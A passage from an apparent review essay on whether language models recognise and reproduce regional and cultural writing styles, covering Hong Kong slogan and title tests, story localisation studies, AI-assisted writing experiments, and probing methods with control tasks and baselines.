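For slogans the correlation is only about 0.44, so more of the mismatch remains. Qwen2.5-32B was the best at recognising slogans, but its control when writing them was only 13 points. A model may need only one Cantonese word to recognise a Hong Kong slogan, but writing such a slogan can take a whole passage of natural Cantonese and a joke that works. For titles, recognition is harder than writing. A model can write a typical Hong Kong title by adapting the plot freely, but the recognition test also includes untypical titles, such as 挑戰者1號 for *Ready Player One*.

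Some of the difficulty with slogans may come from the language rather than the style. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues trained Cantonese models for *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) partly because, by their account, no open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) produces colloquial Cantonese. One of their intermediate versions started its reasoning in Cantonese but drifted into formal Chinese, writing 現在 for "now" instead of the Cantonese 而家. Cheng and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss such failures, because a model can choose the correct letter without writing any Cantonese.

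The same gap exists in English. Painter, Srirag and colleagues observe in *DiaLLM* (2026) that models increasingly understand dialects but still answer in standard, mostly American English. Models don't always understand a dialect better than they write it, though. In *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026), which tests the German dialect of Mainz, models struggled both to define dialect words and to produce them.

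### What the automatic judge rewards

The classifier that judged the writing is built on a language model. Wang and colleagues fed real titles and slogans through Qwen3-8B, took the hidden states from two of its last layers and averaged them over the tokens. They then trained two small neural networks to predict the region, one for titles, which was right 82% of the time, and one for slogans, which was right 90% of the time. Qwen3-8B's own answers in the recognition test were right only 66% of the time for titles and 71% for slogans, but the classifiers were trained on more than a thousand films and two thousand slogans.

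A classifier trained this way picks up whatever separates the regions in its training texts. The word 香港 is one of the most frequent in the real Hong Kong slogans, so a model that inserts it may well score higher for the habit Wang and colleagues criticise. Adding 嘢 or a few words of English could raise its score in the same way. Oddly, the classifier was also more accurate on GPT-4.1's Hong Kong titles (93.6%) than on real titles overall (82%). The 82% combines Hong Kong and mainland titles, so the classifier may simply be better on Hong Kong ones. If it isn't, GPT-4.1's titles match the features it associates with Hong Kong more closely than real titles do, as a caricature would.

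The low scores for slogans are uncertain for a different reason. The judge was trained on texts averaging about 48 characters, but the China Life slogan written for Hong Kong has eleven, and nobody knows how well the judge works on text that short. There is no sign that it gives higher scores to models from its own family, as Qwen3-8B had the lowest score for Hong Kong slogans.

Painter and colleagues show that a classifier and human readers can differ widely in how they judge dialect writing. They trained models to write Australian, Indian and Northern British English, with a reward based partly on a classifier that detects 135 dialect features. Of their three training methods, the one that optimised this reward most strongly did not produce the writing that people judged most dialectal. It also produced the fewest recognisable dialect markers in all three model families. Wang and colleagues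 did not train their models against their judge, so the models had less opportunity to exploit its weaknesses, but a high score from it still does not show that the writing would convince a reader in Hong Kong.

Wang and colleagues therefore also had people judge the texts. They sampled 240 titles and 240 slogans from each of three models (GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode). One annotator from Hong Kong and one from the mainland decided whether each text sounded like Hong Kong, the mainland or neither, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement was good, at 0.776 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. These judgements are better evidence of style than the classifier's, though seeing 香港 in a slogan can also sway a person.

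### Cantonese words and remembered titles

Cantonese wording survives script conversion. In *RegioZH*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this wording matters inside a model. They compared the last-layer states for informal Hong Kong sentences with those for sentences from other regions, using a distance that is near zero when two groups of texts look alike. Converting the Hong Kong sentences to simplified characters reduced the distance from 1.215 to 0.75, and rewriting them in formal Chinese reduced it to 0.11. Most of the difference therefore came from informal, largely Cantonese, wording. The sentences came from a vocabulary test, so the result doesn't rule out a Hong Kong style in formal writing, but it shows that Cantonese wording could easily account for success on slogans.

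Converting text to simplified Chinese can also lose information. Cheng and colleagues point out that simplified Chinese writes 只 for two different Cantonese words, "only" and the measure word 隻, used for counting eggs. Software that converts the text back to traditional characters could choose the wrong one, leaving a new clue that the text had been simplified.

The frequent words in Hong Kong titles, such as 奇兵 ("wonder soldiers") and 無敵 ("invincible"), are ordinary written Chinese. Titles are therefore a cleaner test of style than slogans, and models do worse on them. Models can also answer wrongly when the cue is obvious. *DialectLLM* (2026) uses English conversations with plain dialect differences, such as "car park" for "parking lot", and every model it tests averages below 40% on one of the dialects.

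The main concern about the title results is that models may have memorised the answers, since TMDb and Wikipedia list films' regional titles and models may have trained on those pages. No model has memorised all the titles, or the best score would be far above 80%. Still, Wang and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for famous and obscure films, or for films released after a model's training ended. Their data would allow the second comparison, since it includes films dated as late as 2027. That comparison would require checking the dates in their appendix, which lists June 2024 as the release date of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, although OpenAI released both in April 2025.

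All eighteen models date from 2024 and 2025, and there seem to be no published C4STYLI results for their successors. The closest newer evidence comes from RegioZH, which tests the meaning of regional expressions with 2,607 multiple-choice questions about usage in five Chinese-speaking regions. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a later model than GPT-4.1, scored 61.5% on the Hong Kong questions and 81.0% on the mainland ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 80.8% on the Hong Kong questions, almost level with the human score of 81.5%. A model can thus answer questions about Hong Kong vocabulary about as well as people do, but this doesn't show whether it would recognise a Hong Kong title without any Cantonese in it. Zheng and colleagues also found that converting the Hong Kong questions to simplified characters substantially lowered scores, while converting the Taiwanese questions did not. For Hong Kong, the traditional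 characters may work partly as a label that helps a model choose the local meaning.

### Place names in song lyrics

*Probing Cultural Signals in Large Language Models through Author Profiling* (2026) tests recognition across more regions, using song lyrics. Lafargue, Guerra-Adames and colleagues collected 10,808 songs by 2,973 solo singers and translated the non-English ones into English, which removed a large cue, the original language. They then asked seven models which of six continental regions each singer came from. They call this attribute ethnicity, meaning a cultural identity that shows in language. Lyrics contain topics and places as well as style, and a model may use any of these to answer correctly.

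The best model, Mistral-24B, identified the correct region 44% of the time on a set with equal numbers of songs from each region, where guessing would give about 17%. Models did better on longer lyrics, just as they did better on slogans than on titles. Most models defaulted to North America when they had little evidence. The more cultural references a model identified in a song, the less likely it was to answer North America (a correlation of −0.31) and the more likely it was to be right (0.28). With one detailed prompt, Qwen-7B never answered Oceania or South America.

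Songs by Hayley Westenra, a singer from New Zealand, suggest that models relied more on place names than on style. Across fifteen of her songs, the models identified Oceania only 9% of the time, and for fourteen of the songs at most one model got it right. The exception was *Pokarekare Ana*, whose lyrics mention the Waiapu, a river in New Zealand. About 90% of the answers for that song were correct. Because the singer is the same throughout, this comparison is stronger evidence than the models' own explanations, which may not reflect how they reached their answers. One song can't prove the point, since it may differ from the others in more than the river, but a general sense of Westenra's style should have helped with at least some of the other fourteen.

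Models sometimes give more weight to their impression of a song's style than to a place name in its lyrics. Shakira's *Hay Amores* mentions the Magdalena River. Qwen-7B correctly located the river in Colombia but then wrongly chose Europe, because it judged the lyrics to be like Spanish or Portuguese poetry. When Lafargue and colleagues told models to ignore themes and emotions, accuracy generally rose a little, from 38% to 42% for Llama-8B. The models had evidently mistaken the subject or mood of some songs for cultural style.

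Translation makes this a hard test of style because it may lose rhyme, dialect and word order. Mistral Small, which did the translation, is the same model as Mistral-24B, which scored best. It did significantly better on the songs it had translated than on those already in English. Its own phrasing may have helped it, although using a different model's translation changed overall accuracy by only about three percentage points. Translation can't explain why songs written in English were also often hard to place when the singer was not North American.

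## When a model writes for a culture, does more than the vocabulary change?

An eleven-character slogan has little room for anything beyond a place name, but in a story of several hundred words the plot, values, pacing and tone can all change along with the names. Bhatt and colleagues distinguish two ways of adapting a story to a culture. Templated localisation puts cultural markers into a story that would suit any country. For example, Mark stops at a coffee shop in Chicago after baseball practice, notices that he has too much change and takes it back, and Biren does the same at a tea shop in Bangalore after cricket practice. Holistic localisation changes the story itself. For example, Biren drives an auto-rickshaw through Mumbai's traffic and turns round on his way home to return a bag that a passenger left behind.

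Plots and values are part of a story's content, but they are still relevant to style. If a model asked for an Indian story changes only the names and foods, it isn't changing how it tells the story either.

### Deleting the words that give a country away

Bhatt and colleagues asked five models to write children's stories in English, each about a given topic, such as honesty, for a child of a given nationality. They used 125 topics, most drawn from surveys and theories of how values vary, and 193 nationalities. Each model wrote five stories for every combination, 120,625 in total. Because the topic stays fixed while the nationality varies, consistent differences between the stories should come from the nationality.

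The researchers then scored how closely each word *w* is associated with each nationality *c*, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(*w*, *c*) = ln[ *p*(*w*, *c*) / (*p*(*w*) *p*(*c*)) ] / −ln *p*(*w*, *c*).

Here *p*(*w*, *c*) is how often the word and the nationality occur together, and *p*(*w*) and *p*(*c*) are how often each occurs overall. A word equally common in every country's stories scores zero, and a word found only in one country's stories scores high for that country.

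Next they replaced the top-scoring words for each nationality with blanks, starting with the top 1% of the vocabulary and working upwards. At each step, a classifier predicted each story's nationality. On complete stories by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, its F1 score, which combines how many of a country's stories it finds with how often it is right when it names that country, was 0.968. Guessing would score 0.005. The score fell to that level once the researchers blanked out 11% of the vocabulary. Blanking out random words also lowered the score, but more slowly.

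Stories that a classifier can't tell apart might still have nothing in common, so the last step measures how similar the remaining texts are. For example, a one-sentence story might be "A cat sat on the table" for one country and "A dog sat on the floor" for another. Each contains three four-word sequences, and none of them match. If "cat", "table", "dog" and "floor" are the markers, blanking them out turns both sentences into "A … sat on the …". With the blank counted as a word, all three sequences now match, and the overlap rises from 0 to 1. If the second story were "Nobody lets the dog in at night", the two sentences would still differ after the markers were blanked out.

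The overlap columns below give the average share of distinct four-word sequences common to two stories on the same topic but for different nationalities.

| Model | Vocabulary removed before the classifier is guessing | Overlap, complete stories | Overlap, markers removed | Overlap, random words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 2.99% | 3.76% | 1.41% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 1.61% | 2.06% | 0.80% |
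| Gemma 3 12B | 9% | 0.75% | 1.25% | 0.44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 0.93% | 1.25% | 0.40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 2.18% | 2.82% | 1.20% |

Removing the markers raised the overlap in every model, by 26% to 67%. A second measure, based on the longest text that two stories share, rose by 12% to 23%. The phrase "there lived a young boy named …" appeared for all 193 nationalities, with Timmy as the name for America and Liwei for China, and "… became a role model" appeared for 192. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the models mostly insert markers into a generic template.

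Even without the markers, two GPT-4o mini stories on the same topic for different countries share only about 2% of their four-word sequences. This doesn't rule out a common plot, because two retellings of one plot in different words would share almost none of these sequences. The direct evidence is for a common stock of phrases, and how far the stories also share a plot, a tone or a pace remains open.

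### Is the removed vocabulary only names and foods?

The figure of 9% to 17% is a share of the vocabulary of all the stories pooled together. The stories for any one country use only part of that vocabulary, so the share of their own words is higher. If the pooled vocabulary had 50,000 words, 11% would be 5,500 words per country, which could include many ordinary words that are only slightly more common in that country's stories. The researchers' lists contain some words of this kind. The markers for Japan in Llama 3.3 70B's stories include "courteous" as well as "samurai", and those for Germany in Llama 3.1 8B's stories include "punctual" and "thorough".

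A punctual hero differs from a courteous one in more than name. And if a model used slightly different everyday words for each country, as a regional style might require, the method would count those words as markers and delete them. It therefore can't distinguish a template with local names from a style made up of many small wording preferences.

The classifier's failure is also weaker evidence than it looks. Bhatt and colleagues trained it only on complete stories, where names and places make the task easy, so it could do well without learning anything subtler. Training a new classifier on the blanked-out stories would show whether subtler signs exist. They may, since stories for the same nationality still overlap more than stories for different ones (2.47% against 2.06% for GPT-4o mini). The researchers accept that some signal of nationality remains.

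The comparison with random words also has a problem, because each nationality seems to have had its own random list. Removing the random words roughly halved the overlap between nationalities but left the overlap within each nationality about the same or higher. Blanking out "sat" in one country's stories and "on" in another's would break up a phrase that both contain, whoever wrote them. Removing real markers rarely does this, because a word that all countries share isn't strongly associated with any of them. The increase in overlap compared with the complete stories is better evidence, but human stories would probably show some increase too, since "there once was a boy called …" is an old way to begin a story.

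Bhatt and colleagues did not compare the models with human writers. They also used one short prompt, one language and one genre, children's stories, which are formulaic in many countries. All five models were already old when the study appeared in 2026.

A human baseline exists for stories in general, but not for stories by country. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compares stories that people wrote for 44 prompts on a Reddit forum with stories that ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, wrote for the same prompts. A judge, usually an automatic one, read a reference story and picked which of two other stories had the more similar narrative. When the reference and one candidate came from the same model, the judge picked that candidate 80% to 90% of the time for most models. When people had written both the reference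 and one candidate, the judge picked the human candidate only 31% of the time.

This comparison is between many human authors and one model at a time, and a single author might also repeat themselves if they answered a prompt twice. But the models' stories also resembled those of other models more than they resembled human ones. The sameness therefore isn't limited to the older models that Bhatt and colleagues tested, and writing a short story to a prompt doesn't fully explain it. It is still unknown whether human stories for 193 nationalities would differ more once the markers were removed.

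### The same plot in 236 countries

Rettberg and Wigers (2025) looked directly at plots in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*. They had GPT-4o mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries, using prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". Typically, the protagonist lives in or returns to a small town, finds that the community is losing touch with its traditions, and fixes this by organising an event. In a story for Ghana, the young people are absorbed in their smartphones until the protagonist holds a festival and teaches them the old dances.

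The Norwegian stories contain fjords, forests and heroines called Freya, a rare name in Norway today. Rettberg and Wigers contrast them with the country's best-known folk tales, in which Askeladden, the Ash Lad, leaves home, defeats his opponents by trickery, wins a princess and half the kingdom, and never goes back. Contemporary Norwegian fiction would have been a better standard for modern short stories than old folk tales. The American stories do have a close human counterpart in Hallmark films. In a New York Times analysis of 424 of these films, which Rettberg and Wigers cite, 40% had a heroine who returns to the small town where she grew up.

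The country label in the prompt evidently affected events and mood as well as names, though mostly through stock associations. Many of the Norwegian heroines meet a guardian spirit in the forest, while the American stories contain nothing supernatural. In one Palestinian story, soldiers attack a group of young men, and the story ends with the conflict unresolved. In the Israeli stories, war stays in the background and neighbours reconcile.

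Rettberg and Wigers read four countries' stories closely and sampled others instead of reading all 11,800. They found that after about ten stories per country, the same content kept recurring. They also asked whether the prompt itself produced the similarity. It may have, because a human writer asked for "a potential Norwegian story" might also write about heritage and fjords. Small changes in wording did affect the output. When the researchers dropped "potential", the model usually wrote in the country's language instead of English.

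A more specific request may move a model further from the generic story. Rathore (2026), in *Which India Survives Translation?*, asked Claude Sonnet and Gemini for 54 pieces in three Indian traditions: a Rajasthani epic, classical Tamil poetry and Bengali folk tales. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the pieces were on average closer to real texts from their own tradition (0.55 to 0.66) than to those from the other two (0.41 to 0.56). Some of this difference may come from names that occur in both the prompts and the real texts, such as Pabuji, the epic's hero. Requests in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali gave lower scores than requests in English. But the real texts were English translations and the measuring tool was built for English, so a piece written in Bengali could score low however close it was to the tradition.

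### Readers who know the place

Cultural details can also be wrong, which neither word counts nor plot summaries reveal. *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recruited 108 people from 71 places in India to read stories set in their own city, town or village. Six models had written the 540 stories, in English and 13 Indian languages. The readers found at least one misrepresentation in 88% of the stories, and an average of 5.4 per story.

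The categories of error came from earlier discussions and surveys about stories by GPT-4. One of those stories has a Hindu temple priest called Father Thomas, and another describes khakhra, a ready-made Gujarati snack, as freshly cooked. Other details are accurate but clichéd, such as the filter coffee in a South Indian home. One participant concluded, "I would say the writer is not from India".

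Most of these errors concern cultural knowledge, but the models correctly answered 77% of the English questions based on these errors, so a lack of knowledge explains only some of them. The readers' ratings are more relevant to style. Readers scored how relatable each story was from 1 to 5, and the scores correlated only weakly with the number of errors (−0.27). Llama 3.3 70B made slightly fewer errors per story than Gemini 2.5 Pro (3.5 against 3.9), but it included about half as many cultural details (46 against 87) and received a lower rating (3.3 against 4.1). Avoiding errors by staying generic did not make a story feel local. Something else affected the ratings, perhaps plot or tone, but the design can't separate the two. The readers also didn't rate any stories by human authors, and people looking for mistakes would presumably find some in those too.

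### What happens to people's own style

Writers who use an AI assistant already have a style, so researchers can measure how much the assistant changes it. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) reports the first experiment to do this across cultures, which dates from 2024 and used GPT-4o. In it, 60 Indian and 58 American participants wrote four short texts in English: one about a favourite food, one about a public figure, one about a festival, and a request to their boss for leave. Some wrote alone, while others could accept AI suggestions of up to ten words as they typed.

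Suggestions raised the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of Indian and American texts from 0.48 to 0.54. They also made texts more alike within each country. A classifier that told Indian from American authors was right 90.6% of the time on texts written without suggestions and 83.5% on texts written with them. For the email to the boss, which gives writers little reason to mention food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. That is barely better than the 55% it would have scored by always answering "Indian", since 36 of the 65 people who had suggestions were Indian.

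Much of this convergence can be explained without any change in people's writing habits. Accepted suggestions made up 53% of the average Indian text and 42% of the average American one, so a large part of both came from the same model, GPT-4o. A more informative result is that suggestions shifted Indians' writing toward that of unassisted Americans more than they shifted Americans' writing toward that of unassisted Indians, although both effects were small.

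Agarwal and colleagues argue that the change went deeper than missing cultural references. Their classifier still did worse on the AI-assisted texts when given only a few randomly chosen numbers from each text's embedding. This is weak support, because each number can reflect many properties, including references to food and festivals. Their check on grammar is more convincing. Suggestions did not significantly reduce grammatical errors in the Indian texts, so corrected English doesn't explain the convergence. Style changed too. When both groups wrote alone, Indian participants clearly repeated words more than Americans did, but with suggestions they repeated words about as little. The content also became vaguer. One participant writing alone described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, while another, with suggestions, wrote of a time "filled with happiness and warmth".

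A newer experiment tests style more directly, because its participants had the same things to say. For *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Gao and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each write three emails to a superior in their native language. In these emails, they asked for a favour, disagreed with a decision or refused a task. They wrote the first email without help, then received a direct draft for one of the remaining emails and an indirect draft for the other, in varying order. The indirect draft of the request for leave includes "I apologize for this selfish request", while the direct one describes missing the wedding as "truly not an option for me".

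The researchers counted markers of indirectness and politeness, such as apologies and softened requests, per 100 words. Without AI, the Japanese participants' emails contained significantly more of them than the Americans' emails. The direct draft lowered the Japanese participants' count by 3.70, while the indirect draft raised it by only 0.23. For the Americans, the indirect draft raised the count by 4.90, and the direct draft lowered it by 0.53.

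Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts have more influence when they clash with the writer's culture, but there is a simpler explanation. On average, more than 85% of the words in the final emails came from the draft, so both groups ended up close to the draft's style. The size of each group's shift therefore mostly reflects how far from the draft it began. The results show how readily people accept a draft, but not that an unfamiliar style influences them more.

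The experiment probably exaggerates what happens in ordinary use. The researchers chose the most contrasting drafts they could get from GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also analysed only people who had asked for both drafts, which kept nearly all the Japanese participants but only 89 of 139 Americans.

### A default style and an available one

A model's default is what it writes most often when the prompt gives little detail. Suppose a model asked for a Norwegian story writes in a recognisably Norwegian style 5% of the time and in a generic style otherwise. Among 50 stories, two or three would be in the Norwegian style, and a reader looking for the common plot would treat them as exceptions. The model could still write that way, and a more detailed prompt might make it do so more often.

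Prompts shift models away from their defaults. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, GPT-4o always suggested pizza or sushi as the first food and Christmas as the first festival. In the researchers' earlier test, however, it switched to Indian suggestions once the text already written gave an Indian context. Models also moved away from their defaults when they wrote Hong Kong titles for Wang and colleagues.

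The drafts that Sakai and colleagues collected give the clearest example of a change in style. The three models wrote emails for the same nine situations from English and Japanese prompts. The English emails averaged 7.75 markers of indirectness and politeness per 100 words, and the Japanese emails, which the researchers translated before counting, averaged 10.48. The models made the same requests more indirectly and politely in Japanese. But Japanese business correspondence has many set phrases, which a model learns along with the language. The result doesn't show that a model would write an English email in the same manner, or that it could distinguish between two regions that both write standard Chinese.

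Some of the sameness may also come from the training a model receives after it first learns from text. D K and Hatzel tested three versions of the small open model OLMo 3 7B, saved at successive stages of this training. The earliest version's stories resembled each other less than those of any other model they tested. Later training could make a style rarer in the output without erasing what the model had learned about it.

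A change in the output also doesn't prove that a model encodes a style. Rettberg and Wigers suggest that Freya, forests and fjords may form a cluster inside GPT-4o mini that stands for Norwegianness and has nothing to do with actual Norwegian stories. Such a cluster would affect what the model writes, but the model could still be responding only to the label, because every prompt for a Norwegian story contained the word "Norwegian". An internal state that encoded the style would also respond to an unlabelled story by a Norwegian author that mentions neither Freya nor fjords.

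## What can a classifier trained on hidden states show?

Researchers train a classifier, called a probe, on a model's hidden states to look for an internal state that would respond to a Norwegian story even if the story weren't labelled as Norwegian. Stories and emails alone can't show whether a model has such a state. Probes often reach high accuracy for reasons that have little to do with style, so much of the work is ruling out those reasons.

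### Training a probe step by step

Suppose we have a few hundred Hong Kong and mainland slogans in the same script. We run each one through the model, with nothing in the prompt that names a region, and record the hidden state of every token at every layer. At a given layer, we then average the hidden states over the slogan's *T* tokens:

*h* = (*h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> + … + *h*<sub>T</sub>) / *T*.

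*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses the last token's hidden state instead, which can draw on the whole text because every other token comes before it.

The probability of Hong Kong is again *p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>). Training looks for the *w* and *b* that minimise

−(1/*N*) Σ [ *y*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) ln(1 − *p*ᵢ) ] + λ‖*w*‖².

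Here *N* is the number of training slogans, and *y*ᵢ is 1 for a Hong Kong slogan and 0 for a mainland one. The first term is the log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. A Hong Kong slogan adds 0.11 to the sum if the probe gives Hong Kong a probability of 90%, and 2.30 if it gives 10%. The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly.

A hidden state often contains more numbers than there are texts to train on. Jackson and colleagues, for example, trained probes on 216 texts, each represented by 2,560 numbers. A linear probe can then almost always separate the training texts perfectly, even if the labels are random. Its accuracy is therefore informative only on texts it has not seen in training.

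To choose a layer, researchers usually train a probe at each one and compare them by cross-validation. They split the training texts into several parts, train on all but one, test on the remaining part, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. But the layer that scores best out of 35 may do so partly by luck. *The NERVE-ML (neural engineering reproducibility and validity essentials for machine learning) checklist*, a guide for studies of brain recordings, warns that cross-validation overstates performance when researchers also use it to pick the best of many models. Testing the chosen layer on texts that played no part in the choice avoids this.

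A classifier's measured accuracy also depends on how the data are split into training and test sets. *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy* shows this, again with brain recordings. The researchers gave each trial a random label, so the classifier had nothing real to learn. It still beat chance when they split the data at random, because samples from the same trial ended up in both sets. Keeping neighbouring samples together mostly removed the effect. Slogans from one advertising campaign could cause the same problem, since a probe could identify the region by recognising the campaign. Each campaign should therefore go entirely into either the training set or the test set.

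### What can each comparison rule out?

The easiest check is to shuffle the labels among the texts, retrain the probe, and repeat this many times. If accuracy falls to about 50%, the result with the real labels is probably not luck. But a probe that responds only to the Cantonese word 嘢 will also pass this test, because shuffling the labels breaks the link between 嘢 and Hong Kong too.

A control task tests whether a probe can succeed by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the idea for tasks that label individual words, such as identifying parts of speech. They gave each distinct word a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. "Run" might be an adjective in every sentence, for example. A probe can learn this only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the difference between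 the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe trained on the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018, identified 97.2% of parts of speech correctly and scored 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored about the same on the real task, 97.3%, but 92.8% on the control task. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its high score is weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech.

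Shuffled labels and control tasks are easy to confuse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a control task as assigning "random labels to inputs", which could mean either. Shuffled labels contain no pattern that carries over to new texts, so even a probe that memorises words will score near chance on those texts. A control task does contain such a pattern, which a probe can learn by memorising words.

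Region is a property of a whole text, so giving each word a random label doesn't fit directly. The random labels should follow whatever structure the probe might exploit. For statistics about word pairs, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) assigns random labels to pairs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies hidden states from a chain of reasoning. Position in the chain could reveal the answer, so it gives all states at the same position the same random label. For slogans, one could give each brand a random label. If a probe learned these labels as easily as it learned the regions, its success on regions might come from recognising brands.

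A good probe can have low selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that got 74.5% on a part-of-speech control task, less than 20 points below its score on the real task. That gap would make it the least selective method in the study, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. Hidden states contain the identity of the word, so a method that reads it well will do well on both tasks. This contradicts the assumption behind control tasks that hidden states contain nothing useful for learning random labels.

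Neither check shows whether the model contributed anything, so researchers also need a surface-text baseline. A common one uses TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to words found in few texts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats such baselines.

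Baselines for style can be very hard to beat. In *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026), a classifier that used only sequences of three to five characters, and no language model, correctly attributed 96.6% of held-out passages by Proust, Céline and Yourcenar. Each author was represented by a single book, so the classifier may have relied partly on subject matter and the names of people in the books. A classifier trained on a model's hidden states could rely on these too, so 97% accuracy on the same passages would not show that the model encodes anything about Proust's style.

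*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports all the relevant scores for one task, sorting descriptions into ten emotions.

| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| TF-IDF word counts | 54.6% |
| Probe on token embeddings, before the first layer | 54.5% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

Compared with shuffled labels, the probe on layer 11 gains 53 points. Compared with word counts, it gains nine. The word counts and the token embeddings give almost the same score, which is what one would expect if the probe averages the embeddings. Before the first layer, each word has a fixed list of numbers *e*<sub>v</sub>, so for a text that contains word *v* *c*<sub>v</sub> times, the probe computes

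*w* · *h* = Σ<sub>v</sub> (*c*<sub>v</sub> / *T*)(*w* · *e*<sub>v</sub>).

A linear probe trained on the average of a text's input embeddings gives each word a score and adds up the scores in proportion to the word counts, so it is a word-count classifier. Later layers can add information about context, but a probe trained on them can still use what they retain about individual words.

Probes, which are classifiers trained on hidden states, outperform word counts by more on some tasks than on others. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares the two methods for detecting flattering agreement. With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the probes were ahead by only 0.01 to 0.03 in AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The advantage was much larger in *Structured but Silent* (2026), which uses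 probes to identify what kind of capability a request calls for. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probes beat word counts by 12 to 23 percentage points. Texts with misleading wording would also be a good test for regional style, because they would show whether a probe follows the manner of a text or its most obvious words.

### Measuring what hidden states add to the words

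Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can also mislead. Suppose a model's hidden states reveal the region only for slogans with no telltale words. Most slogans have such words, so a probe on these hidden states would score lower than a word-count baseline, even though the hidden states would contain the information we are looking for.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the words to both classifiers. One sees the baseline features *B*, such as word counts, with zeros in place of the hidden state. The other sees *B* and the hidden state *h* together. The improvement estimates how much usable information *h* adds:

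*I*<sub>V</sub>(*h* → *Z* | *B*) = *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Z* | *B*) − *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Z* | *B*, *h*).

*Z* is again the region, and researchers estimate each *H*<sub>V</sub> from the classifier's log-loss on held-out texts.

The following losses are invented and given in bits. Each region has the same number of texts, and a classifier that always answers 50% has a loss of 1.

| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
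|---|---|---|
| Loss with words only | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Loss with hidden states only | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Loss with both | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Gain by simple subtraction | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Gain by conditional probing | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Conditional probing shows that Model B's hidden states provide more information beyond the words themselves than Model A's do, even though subtracting the words-only score from Model B's hidden-state score gives a negative number.

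The meaning of a positive result depends on what *B* contains. If it contains only counts of single words, the hidden states may improve accuracy only by capturing a familiar four-character phrase or a rhyme. A baseline with character sequences would catch the phrase, but probably not a rhyme absent from the training texts. With few texts, the larger classifier may overfit and do worse on held-out texts than the smaller one, which would hide a real gain. The method therefore needs a strong baseline and a fairly large collection of texts.

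### British and Chinese personas in Gemma

Jackson and colleagues used probes to study nationality in academic writing. They had Gemma-3-4b-it write research article introductions in English from 45 prompt templates. Two families of templates, "base" and "alt", concerned teaching academic English to engineering students. The third, "theory", concerned topics such as engineering ethics and political economy. They paired each template with six personas, three British and three Chinese. Each nationality had a postdoc in English-medium instruction, a postdoc in Chinese-medium instruction and a student. This produced 270 texts of about 210 words each.

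Gemma always chose the most probable next token, so differences between texts from the same template came only from the persona. The researchers recorded hidden states for only the generated tokens and averaged them for each text. They used 216 texts to train the probes and choose a layer, and kept 54 for a final test. They also trained probes for the persona's medium of instruction and role.

| | Nationality | Medium | Role |
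|---|---|---|---|
| Best layer | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Cross-validated probe accuracy | 0.968 | 0.884 | 0.940 |
| Probe accuracy on the final test | 1.000 | 0.870 | 0.963 |
| Accuracy with shuffled labels | 0.499 | 0.504 | 0.575 |
| Word baseline, cross-validated | 0.371 | 0.417 | 0.676 |

In the final test, the nationality probe classified all 54 texts correctly. The researchers also trained it on one family of templates and tested it on another. Accuracy was 0.589 when the probe was trained on the base templates and tested on the theory templates, and between 0.84 and 0.933 in the other five combinations.

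They then used a second probe on individual tokens to find where the signal was strongest. Around these tokens, the texts with British personas contained more hedges, which soften a claim (3.4% against 2.3%), and more boosters, which strengthen one (3.1% against 2.1%). The texts with Chinese personas put more modifiers before nouns (61.6% against 54.8%). Studies of human writing had led them to expect the differences in hedges and modifiers, but one such study found more boosters in abstracts from Chinese-medium journals, the opposite of the pattern here. None of these differences was reliable across all the sentences. Hedges, for example, appeared in 6.6% of the British sentences and 8.3% of the Chinese ones, but the difference was not significant.

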